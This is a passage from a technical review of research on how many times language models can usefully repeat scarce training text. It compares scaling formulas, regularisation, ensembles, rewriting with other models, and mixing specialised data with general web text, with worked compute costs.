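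Those constants accounted for only 71% of the variation in loss across the team's own one-epoch runs. A Chinchilla formula should have fitted those runs well because they repeated no data, and after refitting it accounted for 99%. Lovelace and colleagues then refitted the discounts using the corrected constants. The constant for surplus parameters rose from 5.3 to 3,294, which effectively removes the discount. The original discount had mostly compensated for errors in the original constants. Without that discount, the 2023 formula also favours larger models and fewer epochs.

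This account of the formula is convincing, but it doesn't explain one result. Muennighoff and colleagues also tested their advice with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, hundreds of times the compute of any test in the table. The model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla scaling law recommends reached the lower loss. The compute budget implies that this model had roughly 6.5 billion parameters and trained for nine or ten epochs, against 8.9 billion parameters and seven epochs for the other. Refitting the formula doesn't change the fact that the smaller model did better. The result comes from a single pair of runs, but no other comparison has been done at that scale.

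Chai and Xiong's result falls in between. In their fit, the best use of compute on a fixed dataset is to increase model size and epochs together, each roughly with the square root of compute, until the loss stops improving. For 500 million tokens, the loss stops improving at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Lovelace and colleagues were still getting improvements at eight times that compute. The two results may be compatible, because Chai and Xiong considered only models with at least five training tokens per parameter, and the best model in the table had 0.7.

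For a dataset of under a billion tokens, direct tests favour a larger model and about three to five epochs. It is still unclear what works best for tens of billions of tokens.

### A ceiling that depends on the dataset

In the 2023 formula, repetition can make any dataset worth at most 16.4 times its size, whatever the dataset or the model. Qin and colleagues let this ceiling vary. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, and gave each derived token (a repeated or paraphrased one) an effectiveness η between 0 and 1. With r derived tokens for every fresh one,

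L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + ηr))^β, where η = (R\*/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R\*))

For repetition, r is just the number of extra epochs. If R\* is constant, this is the 2023 treatment of repeated text. Qin and colleagues instead fitted

R\* = K × (U/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41, with log K = 10.93

The formula divides training into three regimes. For a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion unique tokens, the fitted constants give a loss of 2.71 after one epoch. Unlimited repetition would lower the loss to 2.36. Above that value, the run is compute-bound, meaning that more epochs still help. At 2.36 it becomes data-bound, and only new text can lower the loss further. Unlimited new text would lower it to 2.02, where the run is model-bound and only more parameters help.

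The table below gives the ceilings at 20 unique tokens per parameter, using the natural logarithm. With a base-ten logarithm, the first row would be about six million.

| Parameters | Unique tokens | R\* | Most the text can be worth | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4.0 | 5.0 times its size | Largest model trained |
| 3 billion | 60 billion | 2.1 | 3.1 times | Extrapolated 5-fold |
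| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.57 | 1.6 times | Extrapolated over 100-fold |

Qin and colleagues conclude that the four-epoch rule suits only models of about three billion parameters near this ratio, and that larger models should repeat less. The table shows lower ceilings for larger models, but each row also has more text than the one above it. Multiplying out the formula gives R\* = K × U^−0.42 × N^0.01, so the number of parameters has almost no effect on the fitted ceiling, which is higher for smaller datasets. Five billion tokens have an R\* of about 5.8 whether the model has 250 million parameters or eight billion, and could be worth up to 34 billion fresh tokens. That is less than half of what the 2023 formula allows, but far better than the 70-billion-parameter row suggests.

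The near-cancellation could be a coincidence, since the 95% interval for the first exponent runs from −0.71 to −0.15. It also conflicts with other evidence. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on a fixed dataset, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at two billion. The penalty of Lovelace and colleagues also depends on model size.

The effect of dataset size is also disputed. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) argues the opposite of Qin and colleagues' result. Its evidence is a set of language-model runs and a proof that, in a much simpler kind of model, the useful number of epochs grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. Chai and Xiong also found that repeated tokens keep more of their value when there are more training tokens per parameter. After eight epochs, a repeated token was worth nothing at 5 tokens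 per parameter and about 0.65 of a fresh token at 300.

Chai and Xiong attribute the disagreement to how the value of a repeated token was calculated. Qin and colleagues ran a fitted formula backwards, and where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny error in the fit becomes a large error in the number of tokens. Chai and Xiong instead trained one-epoch models on various amounts of text and read the value off their measured losses. When they tried the backwards method on their own runs, the trend disappeared. The direct measurement deserves more weight. It also showed that about a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single epoch on the same text ended up worse than that single epoch, which no formula built on effective data can represent, including the 2023 one.

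Studies seem to disagree about model size partly because they hold different things fixed. When the text stays the same, a larger model tolerates fewer epochs. When the text grows with the model, the best number of epochs hardly changes, and Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, even found a slight rise for specialised text mixed into web text. The first case applies to a hospital or an engineering firm, because buying more compute doesn't give it more text.

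### Paraphrasing instead of repeating

A developer can also have another model rewrite the text, so that each pass presents the same content in different words. Qin and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to produce up to 16 versions of each document, as questions, tables, FAQs and worked mathematics (or in an encyclopaedia style where mathematics didn't fit). They then trained on the originals and the paraphrases for one epoch.

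At 20 unique tokens per parameter, paraphrasing had the higher ceiling for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition had the higher ceiling above about 190 million. Between those sizes, the uncertainties overlapped. At 600 million parameters, the fitted ceiling was 0.7 extra datasets' worth for paraphrasing and 4.0 for repetition. Repetition was clearly better at that size with more than about eight unique tokens per parameter. With fewer, the two were too close to separate, although Qin and colleagues recommend paraphrasing for models of this size when text is very scarce.

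The comparison favours paraphrasing in one way, because the training compute excludes the compute used to write the paraphrases. It may also understate what paraphrasing can do. A single small model wrote all the paraphrases in a handful of styles, so the low ceiling could reflect the quality of that model's writing as much as any limit of the method. Extrapolating from these runs, Qin and colleagues expect paraphrasing to be ineffective from seven billion parameters upwards, but the runs are limited evidence for this because they used models a tenth of that size and one weak paraphraser.

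### From small models to large ones

Nearly all of these experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters. The 8.7-billion-parameter pair from 2023 gives a rough check of the newer formulas at a larger size, since neither group used those two models to set its main constants. The measured penalty for reading 44 billion tokens four times was 0.5% of the loss. The one-constant formula gives 0.6%, but the four-constant version, which fits the small models better, gives 1.8%, and the formula of Qin and colleagues gives 2.1%. The 2023 formula, which was fitted using this run, gives 0.2%.

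So the two most elaborate formulas overstate the harm to the larger model by about a factor of four. The check is imperfect because the text and the model design differed. The one-constant penalty's success is also partly luck, since P is an eighth as large when fitted to the 2023 runs. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt the more pessimistic extrapolations, such as the ceiling of 1.6 at 70 billion parameters.

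The size of the errors is another reason. Qin and colleagues fitted their formula to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict the loss of models of up to 600 million. The typical error was about 8% of the loss. That's respectable for a model 20 times larger, but it is sixteen times the difference between four epochs and fresh text in the 2023 pair. Such an extrapolation can't settle whether a large model should be trained on its text three times or six.

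The second epoch is the safest of the repeats that the four-epoch rule allows. Chai and Xiong estimated that a token in the second epoch is worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens, at every ratio of tokens to parameters they tried. By about five epochs, at 20 training tokens per parameter, the repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones on average. Four epochs are therefore a sensible default when the model's size is ordinary for the amount of text, but too many when the model is very large for it.

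People with small datasets depend less on extrapolation than frontier developers do. Even a model ten times the usual size for a dataset of five billion tokens is close to the largest that Lovelace and colleagues tested. These experiments cover the right range for training from scratch on a small dataset, but all of them started from random weights, and most builders of specialised models start from a base model. An eight-billion-parameter base model has 1.6 parameters for each of those five billion tokens. Repetition did the most damage in the experiments at high ratios like this, but none of the formulas accounts for what a base model has already learned.

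## Experiments that spend extra compute on regularisation, ensembles and rewritten text

Extra epochs stop helping because the model starts to memorise its text. A developer with spare compute can make memorising harder by training a much larger model under heavy weight decay, averaging the predictions of several models, or having a model rewrite the text so that each epoch uses a different version. In experiments on small datasets, these methods have matched the results of training on 1.3 to 13 times as much text. The figure depends heavily on the baseline used for comparison, and the larger gains take thousands of times the usual compute.

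### Tuning weight decay for each model size

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could become on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. Their standard recipe kept weight decay at the usual 0.1 and tuned the learning rate, number of epochs and model size. Overfitting prevented the loss from falling below 3.75.

They then tuned weight decay too, separately for each size. Starting from a reasonable guess, they trained models with one setting a step higher or lower, moved to the best of these, and stopped when no neighbouring setting did better. The best weight decay rose from 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters to 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion, while the best number of epochs fell from 16 to 8. With N in billions of parameters, the losses now fell steadily along the curve

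L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

The separate tuning was necessary. When the team reused the weight decay value tuned on the smallest model, larger models no longer reliably outperformed smaller ones.

The floor of 3.43 for an infinitely large model carries only a modest risk of error from extrapolation, even though fitting three constants to four points is normally a poor basis for such a prediction. The formula puts the largest model trained only about 0.035 above the floor, and using other random seeds moved the floor by at most 0.02.

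Much of the gain needed no extra compute. With tuned weight decay, a model of 300 million parameters reached 3.57, more than half of the way from 3.75 to the floor. So part of what looks like compute replacing data comes from correcting a bad setting. Repetition may also do less harm than the 2023 experiments behind the four-epoch rule suggest, because those experiments kept weight decay at 0.1, as Xu and colleagues point out.

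### Averaging several models

An ensemble averages the predictions of several models. Kim and colleagues trained models of the same size on the same 200 million tokens, changing only the random starting values and the order of the text. Averaging three models of 300 million parameters was enough to get below the loss floor for a single model of any size. The fitted floor for an ensemble with unlimited members was 3.34.

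That figure used settings that were best for a single model. Training each member for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay lowered the floor to 3.27. The members then overfit more, but in different ways, so averaging cancels part of the error. Kim and colleagues take a further explanation from earlier theoretical work. A passage often contains several separate clues to the next word, and a single model tends to rely on a few of them. Models with different starting points learn different clues, so their average uses more of them.

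The joint recipe increases the size and number of ensemble members, and its estimated loss floor is 3.17. To convert this into an equivalent amount of data, the team trained models with the standard recipe on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve to the best losses. By that curve, the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the joint recipe.

The 5.17 figure is for an infinite ensemble of infinitely large models, which nobody can train. The team estimated it by fitting curves to the limits of other fitted curves. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times the data. Kim and colleagues expect the gains to persist on larger datasets because the fitted curves for all three recipes fall at nearly the same rate, but their largest dataset had only 1.6 billion tokens.

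An ensemble of eight models also takes eight times as much compute to run as a single model. Distillation removes most of this extra compute by training one model to imitate the ensemble. The team let an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text freely, mixed the output with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. The ensemble's loss was 3.32 and the new model's was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained directly. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's gain.

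Distilling a single 300-million-parameter model into a new one of the same size lowered the loss to about 3.43, even though the teacher was trained only on the same 200 million tokens. The teacher's output can't contain new facts, so the gain must come from how the second model learns. One interpretation is that the new model combines what the teacher learned with what it learns from its own random start, much like a two-member ensemble.

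The lower losses came with better results on simple tests. On three sets of easy questions about science and everyday physics, the best ensemble did 9% better on average than the best model from the standard recipe.

### The compute price of saved text

The usual compute-optimal run on 200 million tokens trains a 10-million-parameter model for one epoch, which takes 6 × 10⁷ × 2 × 10⁸ = 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Training a 1.4-billion-parameter model for eight epochs takes 6 × 1.4 × 10⁹ × 1.6 × 10⁹ = 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1,100 times as much. The table applies the same calculation to other models from the study. The gains marked "about" are interpolated from the study's fitted curve, and the ensemble rows assume the doubled number of epochs.

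| Trained on 200 million tokens | Worth of the text | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the usual run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One 300M model, 16 epochs | about 1.6 times | 5.8 × 10¹⁸ | 480 |
| One 1.4B model, 8 epochs | 2.1 times | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1,100 |
| Eight 300M models, 32 epochs each | about 3.1 times | 9.2 × 10¹⁹ | 7,700 |
| Five 1.4B models, 16 epochs each | 3.75 times | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 11,000 |

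Going from one large model to five takes ten times the compute and less than doubles the value of the text. The compute is still small in absolute terms, and even the setup in the last row uses less than continued pretraining of an eight-billion-parameter model on five billion tokens.

However, compute grows with the square of the dataset if the ratio of parameters to tokens stays the same, because a developer with 25 times as much text also needs a model 25 times as large. For five billion tokens, the second row becomes a 35-billion-parameter model at 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the last row becomes 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. A well-funded company could manage the first. The second is about an eighth of the compute Meta used for Llama 3 8B, which is a lot for a firm that wants to get more out of its test reports.

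### The same methods on a base model

These methods appear to need far less compute when training starts from a base model. Kim and colleagues' mathematics test started from Llama 3.2 3B, a three-billion-parameter model from Meta, and its scores are averages over three sets of problems.

| Training on mathematics | Tokens available | Average score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 24.3 |
| Default settings | 4 billion | 30.6 |
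| Smaller batches | 4 billion | 34.5 |
| Smaller batches, several epochs | 4 billion | 35.8 |
| The same, four models averaged | 4 billion | 40.4 |
| The same, eight models averaged | 4 billion | 40.6 |
| Default settings | 73 billion | 39.2 |

Kim and colleagues report the ensembles' lead over the run on 73 billion tokens as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. The ensembles may have used no more compute than that run. Four models each trained on four billion tokens process 16 billion tokens per epoch in total, so four epochs or fewer take less compute than one pass over 73 billion.

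The baseline was weak, though, because the run on 73 billion tokens used default settings. On four billion tokens, smaller batches alone (adjusting the parameters more often, after fewer examples) raised the score by almost four points. A better-tuned run on the full collection would probably have scored higher than 39.2, and the ensemble beat that figure by only 1.4 points. Repetition added just 1.3 points, and heavier weight decay didn't help.

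For adapting a base model, the test supports tuning the batch size first and then averaging a few models, since going from four models to eight brought almost no further improvement. It doesn't show that four billion tokens can replace 70 billion for every kind of specialised text. Meta had already trained the base model on a large body of other text, which is one reason so little specialised text was enough here.

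### Diffusion models and random masking

Most language models predict text from left to right. A diffusion language model instead learns to fill in words masked at random anywhere in a passage. Two studies in 2025 found that diffusion models beat ordinary ones when both were trained many times on the same small dataset, which suggested that a different kind of model might learn more from scarce text.

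Both studies used a weight decay of 0.1. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens, with and without heavy weight decay. These are the losses for models with 257 million parameters:

| Weight decay | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Tuned for the ordinary model | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The diffusion model's advantage disappeared with heavy weight decay, and the results at 140 and 664 million parameters were similar. The ordinary model's small lead in the second row means little, because a diffusion model's loss is only an upper bound on its true prediction error. Most of the diffusion model's reported advantage came from comparing it with an ordinary model that was overfitting.

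Random masking still had some value. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict the next word on each passage twice, once with the passage intact and once with some of the input words hidden. Hiding earlier words makes it harder for a model to recognise a passage and recite the rest. The method roughly doubles the compute per step and doesn't change how people use the finished model.

Adding masking to heavy weight decay lowered the loss at all five model sizes and with all five random seeds. The reduction grew from 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters to 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. Masking also lowered the loss on computer code, even though the team hadn't tuned the settings for code.

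Xu and colleagues estimate that masking helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. Like the 5.17 above, this estimate is for infinitely large models. At 1.4 billion parameters and 100 million tokens, a gain of 0.03 is equivalent to only about a tenth more text under the same fitted law. The evidence from practical tests is also weak. The largest improvement was from 45% to 55% on a set of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would score 50%.

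The fitted law may prove more useful than the masking. The Chinchilla formula simply adds its two penalties, so it predicts that going from 100 to 400 million tokens helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. In these experiments it helped large models more. Xu and colleagues therefore combine the shortages of parameters and text before converting them into loss, in a law they call SoftQ:

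L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

U is the number of unique tokens, and ρ sets how sharply the model shifts from being limited by its size to being limited by its text. The team fitted both laws to datasets of up to 300 million tokens, then predicted the losses at 400 million. The typical error was 0.006 for SoftQ and 0.031 for Chinchilla. SoftQ also fitted the results of Kim and colleagues about five times as closely as Chinchilla did.

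Under SoftQ, as under the Chinchilla formula, compute can replace only a limited amount of text. But SoftQ is unreliable beyond the range of the experiments. Its fitted value of E is 0.306, whereas the curves of Kim and colleagues level off at about 1.9. Differences in text and software can't plausibly explain so large a gap, and the two laws would give very different predictions for datasets of billions of tokens.

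### The Slowrun contest

In March 2026, Q Labs' public contest *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) made the larger claim that an ensemble of models with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, had learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model would from a billion. Entrants train on the same fixed text with almost no limit on compute, and the lowest validation loss wins.

The winning entries used heavy weight decay and averaging, and trained each model partly to imitate the one before it. Halfway through training, they also began to pass every token through ten of the thirty layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters.

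Q Labs's list of the contest's records (2026) gives the machine time for each entry. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard model's reference loss at each amount of text, so readers can calculate how much text that model would need to match each record.

| Record | GPU-hours | Loss | Worth of the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 February, one model | 6 | 3.402 | 3.9 times |
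| 26 April, one model | 8 | 3.195 | 6.1 times |
| 4 May, one model | 16 | 3.144 | 7.5 times |
| 19 March, ensemble | 704 | 3.045 | 10.1 times |
| 23 April, ensemble | 2,176 | 3.001 | 12.1 times |

The tenfold claim holds under the contest's rules, but the baseline is easy to beat because it reads its text once and uses ordinary settings. In the experiments of Mandal and colleagues, a single model with 1.8 billion parameters reached a loss of 3.802 after one epoch, which the baseline would need 2.3 times as much data to match. After four epochs the loss was 3.365, equivalent to four times the data. The hundreds of further epochs and the ensemble therefore account for a factor of about 2.5. The gap between this result and the 3.75-fold gain of Kim and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because Kim and colleagues used a baseline that already had the best number of epochs.

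The March record took roughly $1,350 of machine time at the contest's quoted price of about $12 for 47 minutes on eight GPUs. The standard model takes about 30 seconds to process 100 million tokens on one such machine, so a billion tokens would take five minutes. By that estimate, using 900 million fewer tokens took about a thousand times as much compute, or somewhat less if the best standard model for a billion tokens is larger. The April record for a single model cost about $15.

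The first two rows also show a gain that came mainly from better methods rather than more compute. In two months, contestants raised data efficiency from 3.9 to 6.1 times with nearly the same machine time. Going from 7.5 to 12.1 times took about 140 times as much machine time. A firm with a small dataset would get most of the benefit from one well-tuned model and could reasonably stop there.

Mandal and colleagues, most of them at Q Labs, later reduced the compute needed to train the ensemble. They raise and lower a model's learning rate in cycles of two epochs and save a copy at the end of each cycle, instead of training every member from scratch. Each copy serves as a teacher for the next. Finally, they use a small sample of text held out of training to choose how much weight each copy gets. This matched an ensemble of eight separately trained models in 56 epochs instead of 256. With 960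 epochs, the text was worth 12.9 times as much text, compared with 12 times at 256 epochs, so nearly four times the compute increased the multiple by less than a tenth.

Using the ensemble still requires running every copy for each token. The team suggests distilling the copies into one model, as Kim and colleagues did, but hasn't tried it.

### Rewriting with a model that has read other text

The compute for rewriting text comes on top of the compute for training. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, put both costs into one formula. Suppose a share R of the D training tokens are rewrites, made by a model with N_r parameters. For each rewritten token the rewriter has to read about one token of the original and write one of its own, at two operations per parameter each time. The total is

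C = 6ND + 4 × N_r × R × D

Producing a rewritten token with a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes almost four times as much compute as training a 300-million-parameter model on that token, but only about a twentieth as much as training a 22-billion-parameter model on it. Larger training runs can therefore include more rewriting for the same share of their compute.

To find the best share of rewritten text, Roberts and colleagues trained hundreds of models on mixtures of educational web pages and versions rewritten as FAQs, tables, tutorials and worked mathematics. They assumed that rewrites change the loss a model would eventually reach but not how fast extra parameters or tokens bring it there. For general web text, the best share rose from under 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to a predicted 32% at 10²² FLOP. They then trained four 22-billion-parameter models at the larger budget, with shares of 0,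 32, 50 and 100%. The model with 32% did best, and its loss was within 1.1% of the prediction, although the budget was 33 times larger than any used for the forecast.

The loss here is in bits per byte of text, which allows comparisons between models with different tokenisers. The model with 32% rewrites averaged 0.983 over 16 kinds of text, and the one without rewrites averaged 1.061. This result counts against the forecast by Qin and colleagues that paraphrasing would stop helping at about seven billion parameters.

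The trained model also did better than its rewriter, SmolLM2-1.7B, on 10 of the 16, with a tenth of the rewriter's training compute, although the rewriter had a slightly better average, 0.972. A rewriter's ability therefore does not strictly limit what a model can learn from its output. This is less surprising given that the new model had 13 times as many parameters and read mostly original text.

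None of this shows that compute replaced data, because the rewrites contained some knowledge from SmolLM2's own training data. SmolLM2 had trained on 11 trillion tokens, including large collections of code and mathematics that the educational web pages lacked. A third of the average improvement came from one collection of code in 100 programming languages. The rewrites made almost no difference on Wikipedia and ordinary web pages. When Roberts and colleagues tested mathematics and code alone, the best share of rewrites reached 100%, which we would expect if the model was learning these subjects mainly from what SmolLM2 had learned.

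Importing data this way takes a developer little compute, because someone else has already supplied the compute and text used to train the rewriting model. Rewriting five billion tokens with SmolLM2 takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while training SmolLM2 took 1.1 × 10²³.

### Rewriting with a model that has read only the same text

Roberts and colleagues ran a second experiment on a fixed set of five billion tokens to test whether rewriting can replace data without bringing in outside data. They trained each rewriter on those tokens alone, for one epoch, and gave it the same number of parameters as the model that would learn from its rewrites. A rewriter trained this way can't follow instructions, so they fine-tuned it on 4,000 sample rewrites of 1,000 of the documents, produced by GLM-5.2, a much stronger model. The samples totalled seven million tokens.

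At every size from 550 million to three billion parameters, the best mixture of originals and rewrites beat the best run on the originals alone. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13% with a compute budget equal to three epochs to 71% with a budget equal to 24. At the larger budget, about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, the best mixture reached roughly 1.16 bits per byte. The run that only repeated the originals reached a low of 1.24 before rising to 1.51 by the end of training.

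When rewrites made up 71% of the training mix, the model trained on the original text about 4.7 times and on about 58 billion tokens of rewrites once each. This fits the advice to stop repeating text after about four epochs. Training on rewrites made good use of the remaining compute.

There are two reasons to expect a smaller gain in practice. First, some of the advantage of rewriting may disappear against a better baseline, as it did for diffusion models. Roberts and colleagues tuned their training settings on one small model and scaled them by rule, without searching for the best regularisation at each number of epochs. Their runs on the original text alone began to overfit after three epochs, while the carefully regularised models of Kim and colleagues benefited from eight or more, even with far less text per parameter. Second, rewriting helped less with answering questions. The three-billion-parameter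 model answered them better without rewrites until the budget passed six epochs, and the smallest model did so at nearly every budget.

The compute figures leave out the rewriter's training, but the omission is minor. One epoch of that training would add a third to the smallest budget and about 4% to the largest.

Even here, a little outside knowledge may have got in through the sample rewrites. In a side experiment, Roberts and colleagues gave the one-billion-parameter rewriter the fuller instruction training used for SmolLM2. The average loss of the models trained on its rewrites fell by a further 0.046 bits per byte. Programming languages and one other collection accounted for 80% of the improvement, and loss rose on half of the 16 kinds of text. The rewriter most likely learned about code from the extra instruction data. The seven million tokens of sample rewrites in the main experiment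 can't carry nearly as much outside knowledge, so that experiment is still good evidence that compute alone can get more out of a fixed text.

The difference matters most for text on subjects that outsiders know little about. A rewriter trained on the public web can help a model with grammar, general medicine or programming, but it wasn't trained on a manufacturer's unpublished test results, so it can't supply any that are missing. A larger rewriter trained on the same documents doesn't solve this either. When Roberts and colleagues used a three-billion-parameter rewriter to train a one-billion-parameter model, the best mixtures closed at most 22% of the gap between models of those two sizes, and in one case slightly widened it.

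## Experiments that combine a small specialised corpus with general text

Few owners of a small dataset have to train a model on it alone. The model can learn the language and common knowledge from general text, which also slows its memorisation of the small dataset. In some mixtures, a model can usefully train on the small dataset 15 to 20 times, compared with about four times when it trains on nothing else. But processing the general text often takes hundreds of times as much compute as processing the small dataset alone.

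### How much specialised text a base model is worth

The first measurement came from OpenAI, in work by Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They trained some models only on Python code and others on English text first and Python afterwards. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from scratch. They called this the effective data transferred. When Python was scarce, it followed

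D_T = 19,000 × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

where D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and N is the number of parameters.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives about 140 million characters, or 470 times the real Python. The team read a multiple of about 1,000 off their chart for this case, so the formula is only a rough guide to it. With 100 times as much Python, the multiple falls to about 11, so a base model is most useful to people with the least text.

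The exponents also give an exchange rate between compute and data. A model ten times larger transfers 2.4 times as much, and getting that increase without enlarging the model would take roughly 100 times as much Python. This rate doesn't translate directly into loss, because each model's transfer is measured against a model of the same size trained from scratch. Models trained from scratch on a small amount of Python stopped improving as they grew, while pretrained models kept improving, which is the more useful result for someone with a fixed dataset.

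When Python data was plentiful, the smallest pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch, and further training on Python didn't close the gap. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification. They also warned that they had measured only one target, Python, and hadn't tuned the training settings for fine-tuning or for small datasets.

### What more general text can't supply

Theoretical work explains transfer by shared representations: if two kinds of text have structure in common, a model that has learned it from one needs fewer examples of the other. On that account, transfer should be weak where a domain has little in common with general text. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, tested this by fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter model, saved at 15 points during its pretraining, on small samples of five kinds of data. He fitted

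L = (A/p^α + G)/f^β + E

where p is the number of pretraining steps and f the amount of fine-tuning data. More pretraining shrinks the first term in the brackets towards zero but leaves G, the transfer gap.

The gap was 0.166 for recent mathematics papers and 2.570 for biographies from an imaginary world, which GPT-3.5 wrote for the experiment. By the end of pretraining, the fitted pretraining term for the biographies had fallen to about 0.05. Unlimited further pretraining would have removed only about 2% of their loss above E, compared with a fifth for the mathematics papers, so the rest of the improvement had to come from training on more biographies.

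A manufacturer's unpublished test results are probably more like the biographies than the mathematics papers. A small gap doesn't guarantee a good model. The gap for a cat's genome was only 0.548, which Barnett attributes to how little learnable structure the sequence has. His results come from one model and very small samples, so the numbers may not carry over to larger ones.

The small gap for mathematics may also help to explain the 17.5-fold gain in the mathematics test described earlier.

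### General text as a brake on memorisation

General text also helps while the model is training on the scarce text. In a mixture, most steps train the model to predict text it has never seen, so they tend to overwrite changes that help only with the repeated documents.

Mixing in general text and increasing weight decay both discourage memorisation. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) compared them in about 1,000 training runs, using Arabic as the scarce language and English as the plentiful one, with models of 150 million to 1.43 billion parameters. Adding English improved both the loss on Arabic and the accuracy on tasks more than tuning weight decay and the other settings did, and the difference grew with model size. The English text has the added advantage of bringing in knowledge as well as limiting overfitting.

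How well general text protects against the harm from repeating a specialised corpus seems to depend on how similar the two kinds of text are. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, mixed fresh web pages with either academic papers or computer code, and repeated the papers or code up to 32 times. When the papers made up a smaller share of the mixture, repeating them did much less damage to the loss on academic text. The loss on code, however, rose in the same pattern whatever its share. Academic prose is closer to web text than code is, so similarity could plausibly explain the difference, but results from two domains and small models are weak evidence for this.

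### Fifteen to twenty readings

The largest set of experiments on mixtures comes from Apple. For *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models of 101 to 805 million parameters. They combined plentiful web text with limited amounts of German, French, Swahili, mathematics, Wikipedia or scientific papers. The number of times a model reads the scarce text is

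r = h × D_total / D_target

where h is the share of training tokens that come from the scarce source, D_total is the number of training tokens and D_target is the number of unique tokens in the scarce source.

In the experiments that mixed 50 million German tokens with English, each model was trained on about 100 tokens per parameter. A model with 101 million parameters, trained on 10.1 billion tokens, did best when 9.5% of them were German. That is 960 million German tokens, or 19 readings of the German text. A model with 539 million parameters, trained on 53.9 billion tokens, did best at 1.9% German, which is just over a billion German tokens, or about 20 readings. The experiments on the larger model didn't go much beyond 20 readings, so its true optimum may be higher.

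The best share of German fell by a factor of five, while the number of times the model read the German text hardly changed. Copying the percentage from a small trial to a large run would therefore repeat the text far too often. But if the share gets very small, it may fall below a threshold under which the model learns almost nothing from the text.

Training the 539-million-parameter model for four passes over the German text alone would take about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Training it on the mixture took 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 270 times as much, and 98% of that compute was used on English text.

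To explain why a mixture tolerates so much repetition, Sedova and colleagues adapted the 2023 formula for repeated text:

D_eff = (1 − h) × D_total + τ × D_T

L = E + A/D_eff^α + γh

D_T is the value of the scarce text after discounting repeats, and τ is how much one token of scarce text counts relative to a token of general text. D_T stops growing once the scarce text has been repeated enough times, but every fresh English token still adds to the total. The last term is a penalty that rises with the share of scarce text.

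This formula is better used to choose a mixture within the range of the experiments than to extrapolate beyond it. Taken literally, it implies that with enough English a model could reach the lowest possible loss on German from a tiny German corpus, which can't be right and conflicts with Barnett's finding of a gap that more pretraining doesn't close. Even within the experiments' range, the formula is approximate. Following its recommendations wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens, compared with the best mixture found by trial. The 2023 formula, which doesn't distinguish the two sources, wasted 47%.

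### Does a larger model want more repetition or less?

Li and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, mixed one specialised source at a time into web text and trained models with one to seven passes over the specialised text. The best number of passes was five or six for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text. It rose slightly with model size (a correlation of 0.40) and was almost uncorrelated with the amount of unique specialised text (0.02). These results look quite different from those of Sedova and colleagues, who found that the best number was lower for larger models and higher for smaller corpora, and that it could be several times higher than in Li and colleagues' experiments.

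The teams disagree about model size mostly because they held different quantities fixed, as in the experiments that repeat a single dataset. Sedova and colleagues compared models after the same number of training tokens, whereas Li and colleagues kept the number of tokens per parameter constant, at more than 100. When Li and colleagues instead fixed the total number of training tokens, they agreed with Sedova and colleagues that larger models should repeat the specialised corpus less.

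The German example supports this explanation. Both of its models were trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, and the best number of readings went from 19 for the smaller model to at least 20 for the larger, which fits a slight rise with model size.

The amount of unique text explains much of the other difference. Li and colleagues set it at between a fortieth and a tenth of all training tokens. Sedova and colleagues went much lower:

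| Experiment | Unique specialised text, as a share of all training tokens | Best number of readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sedova and colleagues: German, 539M parameters | 1/1,080 | about 20 or more |
| Same study: Wikipedia and papers, smallest corpora | 1/250 | about 30 |
| Same study: German, 101M parameters | 1/200 | 19 |
| Same study: Wikipedia and papers, largest corpora | 1/10 | under 7 |
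| Li and colleagues: four domains | 1/40 to 1/10 | 3 to 6 |

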